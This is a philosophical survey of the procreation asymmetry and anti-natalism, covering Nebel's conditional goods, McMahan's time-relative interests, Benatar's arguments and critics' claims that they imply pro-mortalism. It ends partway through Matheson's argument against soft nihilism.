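We can use the idea of a complaint to identify who can object to an outcome, but not to explain why a happy life is no better for a person than never existing. Nebel tries to explain this in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*. He explores the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better for her. On this view, a happy life and never existing are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. Nebel aims to show how this could be true, and he doubts that any argument would persuade someone who finds the asymmetry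 unattractive to begin with.

He starts with conditional desires, which have an object and a condition. A man may want to scratch his nose on the condition that it itches. Such a desire has three possible outcomes.

- His nose itches and he scratches it, so the desire is satisfied.
- His nose itches and he cannot scratch it, so the desire is frustrated.
- His nose does not itch, so the desire is cancelled.

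If nothing else is at stake, a person should prefer having no itch to having one he can't scratch, so frustration is worse than cancellation. But he need not prefer a scratched itch to no itch, so satisfaction need not be better than cancellation. Nebel makes the same point using the example of a will: a man who wants his children to have his house if he dies next week need not prefer dying and leaving it to them over surviving.

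Someone who wants *p* on the condition that *q* should prefer "if *q*, then *p*" to be true. It is true if *p* and *q* both hold or if *q* does not hold, and false only if *q* holds and *p* does not. Narveson's duties have the same structure, with two ways to comply and one way to fail. Williams's categorical desires can be treated as desires whose condition holds whatever happens.

Nebel then extends this ranking from desires to goods. Something is a conditional good for a person if we ought to want it for her sake, but only on some condition. Frustration of a conditional good is worse for her than satisfaction or cancellation, which are incommensurable with each other.

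The last step is the claim that everything good for a person is good for her only under some condition that requires her to exist. We don't regret, for a rock's sake, that it feels no pleasure. One explanation is that pleasure is good for a thing only if it is or has been conscious. Nebel thinks knowledge may be good only for beings that can wonder about things, and friendship only for beings that can love.

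If he is right, never existing cancels all of a person's goods. Both halves of the asymmetry then follow, because a happy life satisfies those goods, which is no better than cancelling them, while a purely miserable life frustrates them, which is worse.

Nebel's account treats misery as the frustration of goods, which may seem too weak a description of agony. Nebel could reply by counting freedom from agony among the things that are good for a person if she exists. Someone who thinks agony is bad in its own right could instead say that happiness is a conditional good and suffering an unconditional evil. Both versions imply that suffering counts against starting a life, although happiness doesn't count in favor of starting one.

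### What death does to a conditional good

The condition holds for a woman who is already alive, because she has existed and been conscious, and nothing that happens later can change that. If she dies, the happiness she would have had is therefore frustrated, not cancelled. Frustration is worse than satisfaction, so the happiness ahead of her is a reason to go on living.

This depends on what the condition is. If next summer's pleasures were good for her only on the condition that she is alive next summer, dying sooner would cancel them, and she would be no worse off for missing them. Next summer's pains would still be frustrations, and dying would be better for her than suffering them. Death could then be good for someone by sparing them pain, but never bad for them by depriving them of pleasure.

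Nebel's proposed conditions avoid this because they concern what a person is or has ever been. For instance, he suggests that pleasure is good for a being that is or has ever been conscious. The main reason to prefer such a condition is that, under the alternative, no death would be bad for anyone, not even the death of a happy child with a happy life ahead of her. This is a good reason, but it assumes that death can deprive people of something. Nebel's account therefore shows how to combine the procreation asymmetry with the ordinary view of death, but it does not prove the ordinary view to an Epicurean.

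Nebel suggests that some pleasures, such as the appreciation of art, may be good for a person only if she has the capacity to enjoy them. A severely depressed woman who gets nothing from music might seem not to meet this condition, so that dying would not deprive her of the pleasure of music. But Nebel also considers a child who would have become a great musician, and allows that people can have a capacity to acquire further capacities. The woman's capacity to recover her enjoyment of music seems to be of this kind, so her present indifference would not make the loss of that enjoyment a mere cancellation.

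### Ziggy and Addie

Nebel supports his account with a case about early death. In it, an asteroid may hit the earth tomorrow and kill everyone at once. Ziggy is a zygote, and Addie is twenty. If the asteroid misses, both will live to eighty. Nebel assumes that human lives begin at conception, but says anyone who doubts this can imagine Ziggy as a late-term fetus or a newborn.

Many people judge that the asteroid would be worse for Addie than for Ziggy if both would otherwise have very good lives, even though Ziggy would lose twenty more happy years. But if both futures would contain nothing but terrible suffering, Nebel judges that an early death would be better for both of them, and better for Ziggy than for Addie, because it would spare him twenty more years of suffering.

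The deprivation account gets only the second comparison right, because it measures misfortune only by how much future each would lose. McMahan designed his account to get the first right. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, he doubts that death could be a worse misfortune for a fetus of 28 weeks than for a teenager. He argues that the size of the misfortune depends on both how much good life is lost and how strongly the individual at the time of death is connected to the later self who would have enjoyed it. Memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits provide these connections. A time-relative interest is McMahan's term for a stake in the future that varies with the strength of these connections.

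Suppose, for illustration, that a happy year is worth 10 and a miserable year −10. Suppose also that Addie's connection to her future counts for a half on average, and Ziggy's for one hundredth.

| | Happy futures: Ziggy's death | Happy futures: Addie's death | Miserable futures: Ziggy's death | Miserable futures: Addie's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation account | −800 | −600 | +800 | +600 |
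| Time-relative interests | −8 | −300 | +8 | +300 |
| Nebel's judgement | Less bad | Worse | Better | Less good |

Weighting the future by present connections makes Ziggy's loss small, as McMahan wants, but it also discounts Ziggy's future suffering by the same proportion. So if both futures would be miserable, it implies that Addie's death is much better than Ziggy's, which is the opposite of Nebel's judgement.

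Nebel explains this by arguing that the most important goods in a life are conditional on being mature enough to have desires, rational capacities and relationships. Ziggy has none of these yet. His death would cancel these goods, which is no worse than satisfying them but better than eighty years of frustration. Addie already meets the conditions, so her death would frustrate many of her goods. If her future would have been happy, her death is therefore worse than Ziggy's. If it would have been miserable, her death prevents more frustration than it causes, but it still causes some and spares her fewer years of misery, so it benefits her less than Ziggy's death benefits him.

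Some people will reject the judgement about happy futures. Nebel notes that Bradley has criticised it, and anyone who accepts Bradley's formula will say that Ziggy loses more. Simple hedonists will also deny that the value of pleasure depends on maturity. They could still accept that it depends on existing, so the procreation asymmetry does not depend on the verdict on Ziggy.

McMahan imagines a fetus that doctors can save, but that would then have a few weeks of mild pleasure, some neutral years, and months of intense suffering before dying. The fetus has almost no present interest in avoiding that suffering, yet he thinks doctors should not save it. His own repair is therefore to measure future suffering by how much it will matter to the sufferer when it comes, and future benefits by the individual's present interest in them. This gives both of Nebel's verdicts, but it adds the asymmetry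 as a separate premise instead of explaining it.

A second case casts doubt on the repair. Doctors can save the fetus only by causing it a few weeks of moderate suffering, after which it will have some neutral years and then many happy ones. McMahan expects most people to say that the doctors ought to treat it, which suggests that its later happiness gives some reason to save it. He prefers a weaker version of the asymmetry, on which such happiness still counts, but for less.

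McMahan's repair might seem to count against continuing to live even for adults. A woman of twenty is only loosely connected to herself at seventy, so the pleasures of that age would count for little now, while its pains would count in full. McMahan answers that a benefit can be a reason to bring something about and can also make up for a harm. The friendships a woman has at seventy can compensate her for her bad knees even if they give her only a weak reason, at twenty, to want to reach seventy. She is also strongly connected to herself over the next few years, so the happiness in those years counts nearly in full.

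### Is every birth a bad bet?

Suppose a couple think their child would have a 99 per cent chance of a wonderful life and a 1 per cent chance of a miserable one. If misery counts against having the child but happiness does not count in favour, the 1 per cent risk is a reason not to have it, and the only reasons to have it are benefits to other people. Even a life that was certain to be good would include some minor pain, such as toothache, which would also count against starting it. The asymmetry therefore seems to lead to anti-natalism, the view that it is bad or wrong to bring people into existence.

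The distinction in McMahan's 2013 paper between the "reason-giving weight" of a benefit and its "canceling weight" also helps here. The happiness in a possible life may give nobody a reason to create that life but still cancel the suffering in it. Most parents seem to think this way. They don't believe they owed it to their children to have them, but they do believe the good in their children's lives makes up for the bad.

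McMahan argues that happiness does have this cancelling weight, which he takes Benatar to deny. In his example, two couples want contraception, but there is enough for only one. The first couple's child would live for two years in almost continuous pain. The second couple's child would live for over eighty years and be unusually happy, but would suffer slightly more in total than the first child. If happiness cannot cancel suffering, the contraception should go to the second couple, which is very hard to accept.

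But McMahan doubts that happiness can have only cancelling weight. Suppose someone can create a person who would live happily to eighty, a different person who would live equally happily to sixty, or nobody. Most people think she has no reason to create anyone, but that if she does, she should create the person who would live longer. McMahan asks how a decision made on a whim can produce a reason that wasn't there before. Jonathan Glover had remarked that wanting the best apples does not commit anyone to picking as many as possible. McMahan answers that a person with no reason to pick apples has no reason to pick the better ones. He concludes that there is a reason to create happy people, though probably a weaker one than the reason to benefit existing people.

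A defender of the asymmetry can say that the reason was always conditional. Someone who has no reason to make a promise may still have reason, if she makes one, to make one she can keep. The comparison is imperfect, because breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it, but the person who lives to sixty has no complaint about not being somebody else. I think this is a real weakness in the half of the asymmetry that concerns happiness.

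### Extinction and greedy neutrality

Letting happiness cancel suffering within a life does not help when some future people will be miserable and others happy. Nils Holtug argues that the asymmetry therefore favours extinction, if everyone alive would be equally happy whether they carried on the human race or had no children. Among the billions of people they could create, a few would surely be miserable. In a passage quoted in Mogensen's *Do not go gentle* (2021), Holtug says that their misery would count against creating them, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing".

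Mogensen replies that Holtug has misunderstood what it means for a happy life to be neutral. It has to mean that the outcomes with and without the life are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose that one person exists with a lifetime well-being of 5. If adding a second person at 5 left the outcome exactly as good as before, adding her at 6 would too. The two larger populations would then be equally good, although the second person is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off.

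Neutrality of this kind can cancel out the badness of other things, which is why the economist and philosopher John Broome calls it "greedy". To show how this works, Mogensen starts again with one person at 5 and compares two ways of adding two more people.

1. Adding two people at 1 each does not make the outcome worse, because both lives are worth living.
2. Adding one person at −1 and one at 5 is better than adding the same two people at 1 each. One of them loses 2 but the other gains 4.
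3. So adding one person at −1 and one at 5 does not make the outcome worse than adding nobody.

If it did, then adding nobody would also be better than adding two people at 1, which contradicts the first line. The third outcome adds one bad life and one neutral life but is not worse overall. Holtug assumed that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, but a defender of the asymmetry has independent reason to deny this.

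The second line is questionable because some people would deny that one person's gain can outweigh another's misery. But anyone who denies this has a reason for avoiding future misery that does not come from the procreation asymmetry alone. Christopher Meacham, as reported by Simon Knutsson, also objects that imagining extinction raises concerns about culture, traditions and the survival of species. These concerns may explain some of our resistance to Holtug's conclusion without being evidence about the value of happy lives.

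In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen discusses a drawback of greedy neutrality, which is that it can cancel out good things as well as bad ones. Suppose a person at welfare level 5 could rise to 6 if we added someone at 1. Having both people at 5 would be better still, since the total would be higher and equally shared. But having both at 5 is not better than leaving the first person alone at 5. So adding the person at 1 cannot be an improvement either, although it makes the first person better off and the new life is worth living. The asymmetry does not make extinction desirable, but it makes it difficult to say that human survival would be better.

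In his answer to anti-natalism, Nebel criticizes the same inference more generally. The objection assumes that an option must be worse if it is worse in one respect and better in none. Nebel shows that when some things are incommensurable, this rule ranks options in a circle, each worse than the next. His example is abstract, but three plans for creating happy people have the same structure.

| | Ada | Ben | Cy |
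|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 50 | 60 | Never exists |
| Plan 2 | 60 | Never exists | 50 |
| Plan 3 | Never exists | 50 | 60 |

Plan 2 is better than Plan 1 for Ada. It is not worse for Ben or Cy, because a happy life and never existing are incommensurable. Likewise, Plan 3 is better than Plan 2 for Cy and worse for nobody, and Plan 1 is better than Plan 3 for Ben and worse for nobody. If the rule were right, each plan would be worse than one of the others, which is impossible.

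The rule fails in the same way whether it is applied to the possible outcomes of one birth or to the good and bad things in one life. So the couple with a 1 per cent risk can't conclude that having a child would be wrong simply because misery counts against it and happiness doesn't count for it. Nebel thus rebuts one argument from the asymmetry to anti-natalism, but he doesn't say when having a child is permissible, and he admits that he does not offer a complete theory.

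We need none of this to explain why a living person's happiness can outweigh her suffering. Her happiness is not neutral, so it counts in the ordinary way.

### The line between never existing and existing briefly

This view makes a lot depend on whether a person has begun to exist. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer argues that this distinction isn't important enough to justify treating starting a life so differently from continuing one.

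He assumes that a thing becomes a person when it has enough of some property that comes in fine degrees, such as a psychological capacity. In one case, a thing just reaches the required level and is destroyed a second later. A person, Lucy, has existed and died, losing eighty years of good life. In the other case, the thing is destroyed when it is just short of that level, so Lucy never exists. If never existing cannot be worse for her, only the first case contains a loss. We can make that loss as large as we like by supposing that she would have lived for 180 or 1,080 good years, so a tiny difference in the facts would make an enormous difference in value.

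Pummer finds this implausible, though he acknowledges that not everyone does. Saying that the line is blurred does not help much, because a tiny difference could still make it unclear whether an enormous loss had occurred, and he finds that about as hard to believe. He concludes that never existing can be worse for Lucy than a good life.

Broome objects that if Lucy never exists, there is nobody for whom her non-existence could be worse. Pummer suggests, among other replies, that merely possible people exist in some sense without living concrete lives. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, also reject the argument from the non-existence of possible people, because they say it would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone.

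McMahan and Nebel can resist Pummer earlier in the argument by denying that Lucy loses much when she dies after one second. On McMahan's account she has almost no connection to her later self, and on Nebel's she does not yet meet the conditions for most of the goods in a human life. The badness of death would then start close to zero and increase gradually as a person develops. This answer works well for lives of ordinary length but less well for Pummer's extreme cases, because even a small share of an unlimited future can be unlimited. To rule out a sudden jump, Lucy's share would have to start at exactly zero, or the value of her lost future would need a ceiling.

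Wherever the line between starting a life and continuing one falls, an adult is well past it. Pummer also takes a version of the deprivation account as a premise. If his argument succeeds, happiness counts for starting a life and counts no less for continuing one. Carlsmith reaches a similar view more directly. He does not share the intuition that creating happy people is neutral, and thinks that giving someone a wonderful life does something very significant for them.

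## Benatar's view that life is not worth starting, and whether it implies that death is better

Pummer and Carlsmith think that happiness gives a reason to start a life. David Benatar thinks that it never does, and that the suffering in a life always counts against starting it. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, so no life is worth starting and people should not have children. But he also thinks that some lives are worth continuing. Several critics think he cannot consistently hold both views, and that anyone who accepts his anti-natalism must also accept pro-mortalism.

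### The asymmetry between pleasure and pain

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, restates his best-known argument as four claims.

1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. It is good when pain does not occur, even if nobody is there to enjoy being free of it.
4. It is not bad when pleasure does not occur, unless somebody is deprived of it.

He uses them to compare a world in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never does.

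| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

In the first row, never existing has an advantage. In the second, existing has no advantage, because if X never exists, nobody is deprived of the missing pleasure. So never existing is better for X in one respect and worse in none.

"Good" and "not bad" are comparative here. The absence of X's pain is better than its presence, judged by the interests X would have had, and the absence of X's pleasure is not worse than its presence. Thaddeus Metz objected that we need to know how much pleasure and pain a life contains before we can say that starting it is a harm. Benatar replies that the amounts make no difference once we accept the four claims, so even a blissful life with a single pinprick would be worse than never existing.

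People are most likely to question the fourth claim. Benatar defends the third and fourth claims together as the best explanation of four judgements that many people already make. The first is the procreation asymmetry. The second is that it sounds odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not to avoid having one because it would suffer. The third is that parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret, for a child's sake, having failed to create a happy one. The fourth is that we are sad about people who suffer in distant countries, but do not mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

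Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four claims but denies that they support Benatar's conclusion. Draper derives them from a deeper asymmetry, on which a person's pain is bad unconditionally but her pleasure is good only if she exists at some time. This is close to Nebel's idea of conditional goods. Draper adds an account of how to rank two outcomes when the person exists in only one of them.

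Suppose Jane's life would contain 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. If she exists, her pleasure has value, and by the standards that apply in that case her life scores +80, compared with zero for never existing. If she never exists, her pleasure has no value but her pain would still be bad, so by the standards that apply in that case her life would score −10. We could rank the outcomes using only what the two sets of standards share, which is that pain is bad. This gives Benatar's verdict that never existing is better. Draper prefers to apply each set in turn and to call one outcome better only if it is better by both. Jane's existing is better by the first set and worse by the second, so neither outcome is better, but they are not equally good either. A life with 10 units of pleasure and 90 of pain scores −80 by the first set and −90 by the second, so never existing is better by both.

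Draper prefers this method because of the common-sense judgement that a very good life is not worse than never existing. Benatar rejects that judgement as a product of bias, so it alone will not convince him. But he needs an argument for his own method, because when he compares the two rows he assumes that an outcome must be worse if it is worse in one respect and better in none. Nebel's three plans for creating happy people are a reason to doubt this rule, since it ranks them in a circle, each worse than the next.

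Whichever method is right, the comparison changes for a woman who is already alive, because she meets Draper's condition whether she lives on or dies.

### The claim that even the best lives are poor

Benatar says that the asymmetry alone does not show that having children is wrong. It implies that coming into existence is a harm, but not how serious the harm is. His separate argument that the harm is serious is based on the quality of human life.

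*Better to Return Whence We Came* (Sullivan-Bissett, 2022) summarises the version of Benatar's argument in *The Human Predicament* (2017). Even on good days people get hungry, thirsty and tired, and are too hot or too cold. Relieving one discomfort often leads to another, as when a drink leads to a full bladder. Ordinary days add minor illnesses, period pain, queues, forms and unsatisfying work. Everyone also risks something terrible, such as paralysis or cancer, and the combined risk is very high. Most people nevertheless say their lives are going well, which Benatar attributes to psychological biases that make them overestimate how good their lives are.

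Part of Benatar's case depends on judging human life by the highest standard that is logically possible. He thinks that otherwise our limited imaginations will restrict what we think would be good for us. Sušnik (2020), in *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?*, gives two of Benatar's examples. The best-educated people are much nearer to total ignorance than to omniscience, and a vigorous life of a thousand years would be much better than one of eighty or ninety.

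Klampfer (2024) finds this standard unreasonable in *Miserable, Meaningless Lives and Unwelcome Deaths*. When Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in 1:59:41, nobody thought his performance was mediocre just because a pronghorn antelope could have done it in forty-five minutes.

Benatar could accept that Kipchoge ran superbly for a human being and still say that human beings are slow. The greater problem is that evidence that a life falls far short of perfection is not evidence that it contains more bad than good, though Benatar believes both are true of human lives. A woman who knows almost nothing compared with an omniscient being does not suffer from her ignorance, and her life may still contain far more happiness than misery. The distinction affects what his pessimism implies about death, because on the deprivation account a death is good for someone only if the bad in her future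 would outweigh the good.

### Benatar's reasons for denying pro-mortalism

Benatar thinks the asymmetry does not usually extend to death, even though the dead have neither pain nor pleasure. The fourth claim makes an exception for absences that deprive somebody, and he thinks death usually deprives the person as she was before she died, who would have enjoyed the years she missed.

Benatar also holds the annihilation view, that ceasing to exist is bad in itself, beyond any good future it takes away. On this view, death is bad even for a soldier whom another bullet would have killed a moment later. For a patient in hopeless pain, death may be less bad than living on, but it is still bad. Benatar compares this to destroying a great painting that is damaged beyond repair, which may be better than leaving it as it is but is still regrettable.

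The third reason is that people who exist have an interest in continuing to exist, whereas those who never exist have no interests at all. A life can therefore be too bad to be worth starting but still good enough to be worth continuing, just as a film can be too bad to be worth going to see but not bad enough to walk out of. Benatar thinks continued life can be in the interests of someone who does not want it, so he does not reduce this interest to a desire. That puts him closer to Tully than to Williams on what a person without desires would lose by dying.

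Finally, a person who thinks her life is better than it is will probably enjoy it more, which makes it somewhat better. Benatar adds that her view of her life influences its quality but does not determine it.

Benatar does not claim that these considerations always prevail. *Introducing bipolar pessimism* quotes his remark that death "is sometimes a harm and sometimes a benefit". But he denies that his anti-natalism makes death preferable for most people most of the time.

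### Combining the asymmetry with Epicurus

McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012), in *Better No Longer to Be*, try to remove the exception for deprivation. When a person dies, her pain is absent, which is good according to the third claim. Her pleasure is absent too, but that is bad only if it deprives her. If Epicurus was right, it cannot deprive her because she no longer exists, so her death would bring something good and nothing bad.

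Benatar's third and fourth claims together come close to supplying the premise missing from the view that death can be a relief but never a loss.

Benatar answers that a conclusion that requires both his view and Epicurus's does not follow from his alone. He adds that very few people accept Epicurus's view. If it were true, everyone would have to accept that killing someone does not harm her, which he finds harder to believe than anti-natalism. Pro-mortalism would not be alarming either, because it alarms people only if they think death is a harm.

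Sullivan-Bissett replies that someone with views as unpopular as Benatar's cannot dismiss another view for being unpopular. Benatar explains resistance to anti-natalism by psychological bias, and Epicureans can explain resistance to their view in a similar way. She cites David Suits, who suggests that we see that worse injuries cause more lasting damage, and so mistakenly imagine death as the worst injury.

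She is right that a view's unpopularity does not refute it. But probably no one can consistently hold both of these views. Benatar points out that if death cannot deprive anyone of anything, it cannot spare anyone anything either. Sullivan-Bissett answers that an Epicurean can adopt the third claim, on which the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it. Yet Epicurus's main argument assumes that nothing is good or bad for a person unless she experiences it. That assumption rules out both the badness of death and the third claim, as Benatar understands it. An Epicurean could say that the absence of pain is good without being good for anyone, as Pavelich does about the mercy killing of animals. But this would not show that death is better for the people who die.

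### Smoking and an unhappy relationship

McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett also compare living to smoking. Starting to smoke is harmful because smoking is harmful, so someone who learns this after thirty years has a reason to stop, even if she wants to carry on. They argue that if coming into existence is a serious harm, existing must be one too, and that wanting to continue living is then irrational.

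Benatar replies that his claim of serious harm was only about coming into existence. Smoking does its damage gradually, but the worst part of a life may come near its end or already be over. A life like Ruth's can therefore be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. He also denies that optimism makes the wish to live irrational. A woman may overestimate how good her life is and still be right that it is worth continuing. Even an irrational attitude can be relevant to a decision, as a fear of heights is to whether someone should take the cableway up Table Mountain.

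McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett acknowledge another flaw in the comparison between dying and giving up smoking. Giving up smoking reduces harm, but if death is itself a harm, dying is not comparable. So this argument also depends on Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies.

In her later paper, Sullivan-Bissett gives an argument that is compatible with death being bad. She uses the example of Jill, whose unhappy relationship will end in a few months when she moves across the world. The break-up will hurt whenever it happens, but that is no reason to put it off. Benatar had said that death is part of the human predicament and so cannot solve it, and that annihilation is best delayed because nobody gets over it. Sullivan-Bissett answers that a partial solution can be the best one available, and that even if Jill never got over the break-up, delaying it would only add months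 of misery.

The example is persuasive because those months would, by assumption, be mostly bad. If they would be mostly happy, Jill would have a good reason to stay. The example shows that an unavoidable loss need not be a reason to endure misery first, but it doesn't show that most people's remaining years are like Jill's relationship. Leaving also differs from dying because Jill will still be alive afterwards and free to meet someone kinder.

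Sullivan-Bissett considers the reply that the worst part of life often comes late. She answers that discomforts such as queues and full bladders are there from the start, and that if people's earlier years were not bad overall, pro-mortalism would be true for different people at different times. But this second answer makes pro-mortalism much weaker, because many people who are not pessimists think that death can be better than the last days of an agonising illness.

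She also argues that thinking well of life does not show that continuing to live is better. Jackie's relationship is as bad as Jill's, and although Jackie has deceived herself into thinking it is good, it could still be better for her to leave. Benatar agrees that people can be wrong about how good their lives are. In *Misconceived* (2022), a reply to his critics, he distinguishes three groups of lives.

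- Some lives are worth continuing whatever the people living them think.
- Some are so far below the threshold that a favourable view cannot make them worth continuing.
- Some are just below it, and a favourable view may be enough to raise them above it.

Benatar can use his distinction to answer the example of Jackie by saying that her opinion improves her situation, but not enough. The distinction does not show how many people are in each group.

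### Can a very bad life be worth continuing?

Sušnik sets Epicurus aside and asks whether Benatar's arguments support three of Benatar's beliefs at once: that all human lives are very bad, that some are worth continuing, and that some are not. These beliefs are consistent, but Sušnik argues that whatever supports two of them fails to support the third.

Suppose that human lives are very bad because they are short and end in death. A life can be bad in this way and still be worth continuing until it ends. Every life is short and ends in death, so these facts cannot explain why some lives are not worth continuing.

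Suppose instead that lives are very bad because they fall far short of perfection. Sušnik thinks we should then set the threshold for a life worth continuing by the same high standard. Perhaps no human life would reach it, and everyone who thinks their life is worth continuing would be mistaken. Benatar compares the thresholds for starting and continuing a life to marking a student's work, where the teacher measures everything against 100 per cent but requires a higher mark for a first than for a pass. Sušnik asks why work that is "quite awful" should pass.

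Or we could set the threshold by ordinary human standards, so that many lives are above it, but then it is hard to see why those lives are very bad. The botanist David Goodall said at 104 that his life had been quite good until its last year. If more than a hundred of his years were good enough to be worth continuing, it seems strange to call his whole life very bad.

Benatar can answer with his claim that continuing to live may be the lesser evil. Whether a life is worth continuing depends on how the rest of it compares with death, not on how close it comes to perfection. Similarly, a teacher may grade an essay against a perfect one, but a student deciding whether to submit it only needs to compare that with submitting nothing. So even if all lives fall far short of perfection, continuing to live could be better than death for some people and worse for others.

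This makes Benatar's three beliefs consistent, but it weakens his pessimism. If "very bad" means only "far from perfect", a very bad life could contain much more happiness than suffering, and the person could have strong reason to go on living. To keep his stronger pessimism, Benatar has to rely on the claim that the bad in our lives outweighs the good, which makes it harder for him to avoid pro-mortalism.

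### Limbo Man

If the bad in someone's future outweighed the good, the deprivation account would no longer explain why she should go on living. The annihilation view could still explain it, if annihilation is bad enough and worth delaying.

Kamm's case of Limbo Man is the main example in favour of the view that death is bad partly for reasons other than the goods it takes away. Limbo Man has a fixed amount of good life left. He can live it straight through, or he can go into a coma partway and wake up much later to live the rest. His friends and everything else he values will still be there when he wakes. He gets the same goods either way, but he prefers the coma because it postpones the time when everything will be over for him. If this preference is reasonable, the loss of those goods cannot be the only thing that makes death bad.

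Timmerman finds it hard to see how anyone could rationally prefer one of two equally good options. He suspects that people who prefer a later death are thinking of its other advantages, such as living to see a child graduate. Klampfer adds that wanting to delay annihilation does not show that the wish is rational.

In Kamm's own variation on the Limbo Man case, the uninterrupted life would contain slightly more good than the interrupted one. The sensible choice is then to live straight through, although death comes sooner. So even if Limbo Man's preference is reasonable, postponing the end seems to matter only when everything else is equal, which is too little to outweigh years in which the bad exceeds the good.

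### Diego

Timmerman's case against the annihilation view concerns Diego, who is dying of cancer and has nothing good ahead of him. He has two options.

- He can die painlessly now.
- He can suffer for a while and then exist for ever with a well-being of exactly zero.

Timmerman stipulates that the suffering in the second option is very slightly less bad than annihilation. If annihilation is bad in itself, the second option is better for Diego, because he avoids a greater evil by accepting a smaller one. Timmerman thinks the second option is obviously worse, because Diego would suffer and gain only an endless existence that contains nothing good.

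Benatar might object to Timmerman's case if Diego spent eternity in a coma, since Benatar counts irreversible loss of consciousness as annihilation. But the case works equally well if Diego is awake and his experiences are neither good nor bad. His future then resembles the endless grey life that Lee used to argue against the idea that being alive is good in itself.

A second version targets Benatar's claim that it is better to be annihilated later. If delay is worth something, it should be worth some small amount of pain. Suppose a week's delay is worth a millisecond of intense pain, and Diego accepts this trade every week forever. He would suffer an infinite amount of pain, which Timmerman calls absurd.

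This version is less convincing. At that rate Diego suffers for less than a minute in every thousand years, and the total is infinite only because he lives forever. Someone who values existence might think it worth that much suffering. The first version is stronger because the suffering comes all at once and nothing good follows it.

Timmerman considers several replies Benatar could make. One is that each further delay is worth much less than the one before, which would limit how much pain is worth accepting. But Diego should then still accept some pain just to keep existing, which Timmerman also finds absurd. Another reply is that any pain is worse than annihilation. This gives the right answer about Diego, but it makes annihilation less bad than a pinprick, so annihilation could not explain why death is a serious evil. Benatar might also say that annihilation and pain are too different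 to compare. But an eternity of agony is clearly worse than annihilation, so some comparisons are possible. The most promising reply is that some amounts of pain are on a par with annihilation and greater amounts are worse. Timmerman objects that any line between these amounts would be arbitrary, though the same is true of many rough comparisons.

Benatar could instead give up the claim that annihilation is worse when it comes sooner. That would avoid the millisecond bargain, but it would also remove the reason to go on living. Everyone dies eventually, so a person can delay annihilation but not escape it. If annihilation is equally bad whenever it happens, it gives her no reason to live another year.

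Klampfer makes the same point and adds that annihilation could be worse now than later only if existing were good in itself, which he thinks contradicts anti-natalism. He overstates the conflict, because existing might be good only for someone who already exists. It would then give no reason to start a life but some reason to continue one. But annihilation would then be the loss of one more good, and Benatar would have to defend that good against Lee.

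Timmerman also thinks that deprivation can explain most of what led Benatar to the annihilation view. Timmerman's defenses of the deprivation account, such as comparing a death with more than one alternative, already allow us to regret a death that spares someone agony.

### Leak's argument from Benatar's own theory of death

In a 2026 paper in the journal *Utilitas*, C. J. Leak grants both of Benatar's reasons why death is bad, that it deprives us of future goods and that it annihilates us. Leak argues that pro-mortalism still follows, without relying on Epicurus's claim that death does not harm the person who dies.

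The argument begins with the deprivation account. A death isn't bad overall just because it deprives the person of some good. If someone spent almost all her time in torment and had one pleasant meal a week, we would not judge her future by the meal alone. Leak then adds Benatar's claim that even the best lives are very poor, and infers that most people's futures are negative overall.

Leak looks for exceptions, and the best candidate is someone in the prime of life with many interests and few ailments. But Benatar thinks that frustration, illness and worry affect people at every age, so a life would be worth continuing only if its future were unusually free of them.

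A favourable view of life could also make it worth continuing. If someone's future would be worth −20, but her cheerful view of it adds 30, then it is worth +10. Leak allows that this is possible for people just below Benatar's threshold. But Benatar says that life is much worse than we like to think, so Leak places most people, if not all, too far below the threshold for cheerfulness to help.

Leak does not think annihilation changes this result. We can regret the loss of a painting even if it was better to destroy it. Friends mourn someone whose suffering has ended, but they may be grieving for their own loss. The Limbo Man case shows at most that people fear the end, and Kamm's variation suggests that a small gain in goods matters more than delaying the end. The variation compares goods with delaying annihilation rather than with annihilation itself, but Leak's point stands because going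 on living can only delay annihilation.

Leak concludes that, on Benatar's premises, death would be good overall for most people most of the time, if not for everyone always. Leak says the paper does not assess whether life is as bad as Benatar claims.

The weakest step is from "very poor" to "negative overall". If lives are poor because they fall short of perfection, that doesn't show whether the years ahead contain more bad than good. Benatar does say that the bad outweighs the good, but only about lives as a whole. He also leaves "wide open" how often life is good enough that ceasing to exist would not be a benefit. Leak puts most people in the lowest group because Benatar's account is generally gloomy, but Benatar gives no figures that would place them there.

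Leak's step also leaves out how the bad might be spread over a life. Suppose that a woman of thirty has forty good years ahead, worth 2 each, followed by two terrible years worth −50 each. Her future adds up to 80 − 100, or −20, so on the deprivation account, dying now would be better for her than living through all of it. But that gives her no reason to miss the forty good years. By the time the last two are near, she will know much more about whether they are coming, and treatment may have made them far less bad. Someone whose worst years are behind her would be better off going on, even by the simple sum.

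Leak's argument therefore works against pessimists who think that, for most people at most times, the bad ahead outweighs the good, however it is spread and whatever those people think of it. Some of Benatar's writing suggests that he is such a pessimist. If he is, neither the annihilation view nor the interest in continuing to live seems strong enough for him to avoid Leak's conclusion, unless he can explain why that interest should outweigh the bad in a person's future.

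### Matheson's proof

Matheson (2017) makes a more general argument in *The Incoherence of Soft Nihilism*. He uses "nihilism" to mean pessimism about life, the view that no lives are worth living all things considered. "Soft" nihilists add that it can still be better to go on living than to die. Matheson counts Benatar, Schopenhauer and Nagel as soft nihilists, but Nagel is a doubtful example because he thinks being alive is good in itself.

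In a shortened form, the proof runs as follows.

1. According to nihilism, no life is worth living.
2. Something is worth doing only if doing it is better than not doing it. So according to nihilism, no life is better lived than not lived.
3. According to soft nihilism, it can be better to go on living in some way than to stop.
4. To go on living is to live some life, and to stop is to live none.
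5. So according to soft nihilism, some life is better lived than not lived, which contradicts line 2.

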